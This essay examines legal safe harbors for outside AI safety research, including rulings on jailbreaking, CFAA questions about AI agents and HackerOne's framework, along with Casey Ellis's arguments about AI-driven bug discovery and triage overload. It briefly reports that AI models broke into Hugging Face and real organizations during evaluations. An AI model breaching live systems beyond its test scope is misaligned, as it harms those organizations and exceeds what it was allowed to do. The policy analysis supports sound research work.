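AI companies have a reason to ask who is testing their systems, because someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, which is judged afterwards. A company can still act against anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules, because that person never qualified for protection.

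That is a good answer for lawsuits, because a promise that covers only people who followed the rules doesn't help criminals. The threat of a contract claim also deterred few of them in the first place.

It is a weaker answer for accounts, because closing an account does not take back dangerous instructions the model has already given out. Advance registration helps but shuts out some independent researchers. A company could also keep its filters running and promise only to leave the account open. An impostor would then get more attempts at getting past the filters, but not an unfiltered model. The authors say that the counterarguments deserve fuller treatment and more empirical study.

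The risk varies so much by topic that one rule for all research makes little sense. Companies have good grounds to vet people before they test whether an AI system will help with weapons, but much weaker grounds to ban a psychologist for eliciting self-harm advice that an unhappy teenager could get by accident.

### What a company cannot permit

A company can waive its own claims, but it can't make a crime legal. This matters most for image and video generators. In some places it is a crime to knowingly prompt a model for certain images, such as sexual images of children, even to show that the safeguards fail. Many violations of the CFAA are also crimes, as are some willful violations of DMCA Section 1201 for financial gain.

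Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors for testing whether models produce illegal content. They think guaranteeing protection might require a statute, but that a policy like the Justice Department's would be a start. In April 2024 Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, asked the department for such protection, covering research on the trustworthiness of AI as well as its security (Cohen, 2024). HackerOne (2024) reported in October that the department supported extending good-faith protections to people who find safety problems in AI models. The department had not turned that support into a charging policy by January 2026, when Cohen was still citing the lack of guidance as a reason for companies to act.

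### What companies and regulators did next

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in late January 2024, after seeing a draft of the paper. The authors considered this the closest any of the seven had come to a full legal safe harbor, but found its scope ambiguous.

In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 for research on bias in generative AI, and the Hacking Policy Council filed comments in the proceeding. The October 2024 decision granted no exemption for AI research. But the Register of Copyrights stated in the recommendation that several common techniques, including jailbreaking (writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), do not violate Section 1201.

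Ellis welcomed the result, saying good-faith researchers could now use the listed techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA" (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). This slightly overstates the protection. The statement gives researchers a strong defense, but it is not a binding rule, as an exemption would have been, and a company can still send a threatening letter. Alger also noted that other techniques may remain risky. Cohen's title, *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, is more accurate. The decision also did not change the terms of service, so it did not change the status of the psychologist's account.

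Stanford HAI's February 2025 brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The brief shares several authors with the 2024 paper and relies on the same review of seven companies, so it is not an independent finding. It adds that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

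The closest AI counterpart to the disclose.io text is now the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which Bugcrowd's competitor HackerOne (2026) launched for its customers on January 20, 2026. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorized, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. The protection covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or draw out unintended output, but only on systems the company owns or controls.

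Under HackerOne's guide to the safe harbor, the company also should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices, but the guide names no independent body to settle the dispute.

HackerOne's new AI safe harbor has two large gaps. Its commitments do not include keeping a researcher's account open, so it offers legal but not technical safe harbor. Adopting it also does not change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the badge while leaving its main chatbot out of scope. New HackerOne programs get the older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but customers have to opt in to the AI version.

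The leading developers still kept tighter control in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI chose members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissioned their work, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could also apply to a separate OpenAI program to study safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers could not disclose a flaw to anyone else without notice from Anthropic, which said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. By April 2026 OpenAI had also launched a bug bounty for safety flaws, according to *Policy Pulse*.

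### Is a jailbreak unauthorized access?

Before leaving the Justice Department, Leonard Bailey studied how the CFAA applies to security research on AI models. He considers the question unsettled. *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers* recounts that he asked whether a jailbreak prompt can be unauthorized access when the computer is meant to take commands from the user.

*Van Buren* seems to favor the researcher. A customer with a valid account is allowed to send prompts, and a harmful answer is hard to compare to a file that the customer had no right to open. A company could reply that its safety filter is a barrier in code and that the jailbreak broke through it. Its case would be stronger if the prompt returned another customer's data. In February 2024, when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper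 had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

The 2022 charging policy might not help if a court treated a jailbreak as unauthorized access. It protects people who test for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a model's bad advice about self-harm may not count as either. Cohen told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

Courts have started with the separate question of who is responsible when an AI agent visits a website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant in its Comet browser that shopped on Amazon through customers' password-protected accounts. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that the customers' permission did not matter without Amazon's. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal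 appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) and JOLT Digest, the court held that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

The ruling is preliminary, and the case has gone back to the district court. According to EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, the judges noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. They also did not have to decide whether a jailbreak violates the CFAA.

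The reasoning helps companies that make agents but is awkward for researchers, because it attributes the access to the person using the agent. Someone who sends an agent to probe a website may therefore be the one who "accesses" it and need the owner's authorization, just as if they had done the probing by hand. Bailey similarly argues that when an agent drifts from its instructions, somebody still wrote the prompt, and a person who keeps running an agent after learning how it behaves can be held accountable for what it does.

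## What does Ellis say AI is doing to security, and does the evidence bear it out?

Ellis argues that AI has made security flaws easy to find, while checking reports, writing fixes and installing them remain slow. Evidence from 2026 supports this well. There is much less evidence for the next step in the argument, that criminals will exploit flaws on an industrial scale, and Ellis agrees that this has not happened yet. He has a commercial stake in the debate through Bugcrowd.

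### A tool, a target and a threat

On April 5, 2024, Ellis published a post that divided AI's role in security into tool, target and threat. The categories gave a starting point to investors and security chiefs who had been asking him where the AI security industry was heading. He recalled in Techstrong TV's *The Evolution of AI in Cybersecurity* that he had told them "we don't even know what we use AI for yet".

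Hackers use AI as a tool for both attack and defense. AI is a target when someone attacks or tests an AI system, work that AI safe harbors cover. It is a threat when companies build it into existing systems and create new risks there, according to an article in The Stack that used the same three terms. These categories sort problems, so events can't really prove them wrong. Most of what Ellis wrote in 2026 is about AI as a tool.

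### Why attackers move faster

In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, posted on April 8, 2026, Ellis wrote that only "compute and creativity" limit how fast attackers can adopt AI. An attacker who makes a thousand automated attempts still succeeds if 997 fail. Defenders have to get changes approved, and a bad patch can take down a payroll system or a hospital. An attacker can let an AI agent loose in a large company's network, but the company would not let its own agent rewrite firewall rules in real time. Ellis concluded that defense would not catch up on its current path.

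Microsoft's experience partly supports this. Anthropic gave the company early access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April 2026 alone, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. ProPublica reported that Mythos had found hundreds of serious bugs across Microsoft's products, and that most were still unpatched in mid-May.

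Microsoft then sped up its patching, fixing 570 flaws in July, about 620 in August and roughly 972 in September, according to Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026). But Ellis's argument is mainly about customers, who still have to install the fixes. A larger release gives them more to test and more that could break.

The security writer Bruce Schneier also thinks flaws seem easier to find and exploit than to find and fix, and he expects the short term to be more dangerous. In posts on patching, he is more hopeful about the long term because AI is getting better at writing software. Ellis, however, wrote in October that AI could rewrite much of today's deployed software within 18 months, but that nobody could deploy the new versions that quickly.

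### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Saying "only" compute and creativity is too strong, because an attacker also needs an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. In *Dichotomies*, posted on October 26, 2026, Ellis called discovery and exploitation "very different crafts". His example was a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. He thought it would be hard to write one exploit that worked broadly against them, but still advised people to update.

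AI has clearly made security flaws easier to find. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience spent six hours using two free AI models to find, test and report a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations. Experts can do more with AI. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes AI-assisted work at Microsoft that led to 33 CVEs (entries in the public catalog of known flaws) and 38 fixes to the core of the Linux operating system. The team also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

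Far fewer flaws turn up in real attacks than are disclosed. CyberScoop reported that attackers were already using just two of the flaws Microsoft disclosed in July. According to *Running With Scissors* (2026), the disclose.io blog, CISA added 13 flaws to its catalog of known exploited flaws in five days in April, the heaviest week since January. *Почти 40000 CVE за полгода* (Antipov, 2026) reported Microsoft data showing nearly 40,000 new CVEs in half a year, or about 1,100 every five days. The comparison is rough because CISA lists only confirmed cases, and Ellis points out that attackers also use weaknesses that never get a CVE, such as badly configured systems.

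However, *Running With Scissors* also cited a March 2026 Rapid7 finding that exploited vulnerabilities had risen 105%, although this does not show how much AI contributed. Criminals were already using AI by 2025, when Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* described an attack in which AI worked out what data to steal and how much ransom to demand.

Government tests suggest that the models will soon be able to do much more. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own was doubling every 4.7 months, according to *Running With Scissors*. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. The blog also reported that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached three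 real organizations in the same way. These accidents showed that models can break into live systems, but they were far from mass crime.

People in the industry fear what they call the "vulnpocalypse". *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026) defines it as the point where AI can find unknown flaws and write exploits for them faster than people can patch. Ellis uses a stricter definition, under which exploitation must be both commoditized and industrialized, and attempts alone don't count. In October he wrote that the vulnpocalypse had not arrived by that standard but was "somewhat inevitable".

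The first half of that judgment fits the evidence. The second is hard to test because Ellis gives no date and doesn't say how much exploitation would be enough. His April post also described an operator already running an AI system that could attack tens of thousands of targets over lunch. He gave no source, and in light of the October post, the description is best read as an illustration of what could happen.

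### Are the AI labs the authority?

In late August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about 100 other organizations warned in an open letter that companies would have less and less time to patch before AI-enabled attacks. Ellis welcomes the attention AI labs bring to the problem, but he does not consider the leading US labs the authority on cybersecurity, "and certainly not on cyber risk". He thinks their leaders are discovering dangers that security workers have warned about for more than 30 years.

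Ellis is right about risk, but less so about what the models can do. The labs probably know best what their models can do, and a Microsoft manager told colleagues in May that Mythos had lived up to Anthropic's claims. The amount of damage depends on the software that companies run and how quickly they fix it. Niels Provos, who has run security at Google and Stripe, told Resilient Cyber that AI's discovery of flaws changes less than the headlines suggest, because companies were already overwhelmed by them.

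### A queue built never to miss a flaw

Ellis's most specific argument is about triage, the sorting of incoming reports to decide which are real and which to fix first. In *Needle problem?*, dated October 19, 2026, he estimates that AI has increased both real and false reports about tenfold. Obviously false reports are quick to close, but plausible false ones take a skilled person an hour to check.

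Bugcrowd and many others designed their queues to almost never dismiss a real flaw. Checking a false report takes a triager an hour, but rejecting a true one leaves the flaw in place, where a criminal may be the next to find it, and may drive away the researcher. This design works while plausible false reports are rare. When there are thousands, real reports wait behind them, and leaving a real report unread for months is nearly as dangerous as wrongly dismissing it.

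The best figures come from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue, as Ellis relays them. Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and fallen to 24%, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. This comes to:

10,000 reports × 24% × 1 hour = 2,400 staff hours a month

That is full-time work for about 15 engineers. Before the tenfold rise, when there were about 1,000 reports a month, the work would have taken only 420 hours even at the peak rate of 42%. The estimate is rough, since engineers may close some of these reports in minutes and spend days on others.

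It also leaves out the other 7,600 reports a month. Some are probably duplicates, but many must describe real problems that someone has to check and fix. The true reports may therefore be the larger burden for Microsoft, and Ellis's argument about false ones tends to obscure that.

Microsoft does not appear to have published these figures. Miller gave them at Offensive AI Con, an invitation-only event that did not record its talks in 2025, according to Aitel's *Offensive AI Con* (2025). Microsoft's public statements are roughly consistent with them. Microsoft (2026) said in April that it processed "thousands" of reports each year, which fits 1,000 a month before the surge. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) named AI as one cause of the rising volume in May, but gave no monthly total.

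### Should programs limit reports?

Some programs now restrict AI-assisted reports, limit researchers with weaker reputations, or accept one report at a time. Ellis accepts such limits as a way to gain time but calls them a "Band-Aid". A flaw is a risk no matter who finds it, and turning the finder away does not remove it. He would rather improve triage and give researchers the education and tools to send better reports.

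The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the Pwn2Own hacking contest, has tried something like this. It uses AI to filter out poor submissions, so that an analyst looks at "20 cases instead of 1,000", its spokesman told Security Point Break (2026). A filter this strict saves a lot of time, but someone has to check what it rejects, or flaws will be missed again, which is the problem Ellis designed the old queues to prevent. Even with the filter, the May 2026 contest turned away researchers with serious findings because it had no room for them.

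The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, took a harder line and ended their bug bounty on February 1, 2026. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), lead developer Daniel Stenberg had complained that dealing with worthless AI-written reports "hurts and exhausts us", and that bad reports from humans were increasing too.

By April, junk reports were no longer a problem, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The project had tried taking reports through GitHub and gone back to HackerOne in March. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all involved AI. About 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Stenberg was spending hours a day on reports and feared that projects without extra maintainers would struggle.

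Ending the bounty probably explains only part of this, and better AI models are the more likely cause. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said in remarks quoted by Willison (2026) that good AI-made reports had replaced the junk within about a month.

The curl case supports Ellis's view that good reports can overwhelm a project too. But his objection to a "locked door" applies more to bans and caps than to curl's decision to end payments, since people could still report flaws. Better triage also takes staff or money, which volunteers often don't have, so ending payments seems a reasonable choice for them.

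### What Ellis has to gain

Ellis's preferred remedy suits Bugcrowd, which needs researchers to keep submitting reports and customers to keep paying for help with them. Permanent limits would hurt the company. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Casey Ellis on How AI Is Reshaping Vulnerability Research and Patching* (2026), he admitted to "some biases" about the value of community because Bugcrowd is a community.

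HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, has the same interest and reaches a similar conclusion. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague says that AI strengthens the crowd model and that payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026, but also expects routine findings to earn less. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Microsoft's average payout per rewarded researcher fell from $49,000 to about $35,000 in the year to June 2026, even though total payouts reached a record $20 million.

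Ellis is more convincing when he argues against his own interest. In the October post on triage, he wrote "some of this is my fault". By his account, he helped build an industry that sold security to customers who didn't care about it. Vendors competed on volume, which cut their profit margins, and they compensated with more volume. AI then multiplied a load the industry had already encouraged.

### When nobody reads the report

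A safe harbor protects researchers from a lawsuit even if nobody reads their report, but it doesn't get the flaw fixed. A delay in fixing it is more dangerous when others can find it with the same free tools.

Researchers must also give the company reasonable time before publishing. If the company never answers, they have to guess when that time is up, and they could lose the protection if they guess wrong. With a public timetable, they wouldn't have to guess. On the Microsoft podcast, Ellis advised researchers to tell the company their planned publication date, for example 90 days away, and to check in halfway. He added that some products, such as pacemakers, need much longer.

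A deadline puts pressure on a company but does not give it more engineers, and publishing an unfixed flaw puts users at risk. In 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse released exploits for Microsoft flaws, alleging that the company had mishandled reports and withheld payments. Microsoft responded by invoking its Digital Crimes Unit, according to *Running With Scissors*. The disclose.io text would probably not protect someone who published exploits without coordinating with the company, even if their complaints about how it handled reports were justified.
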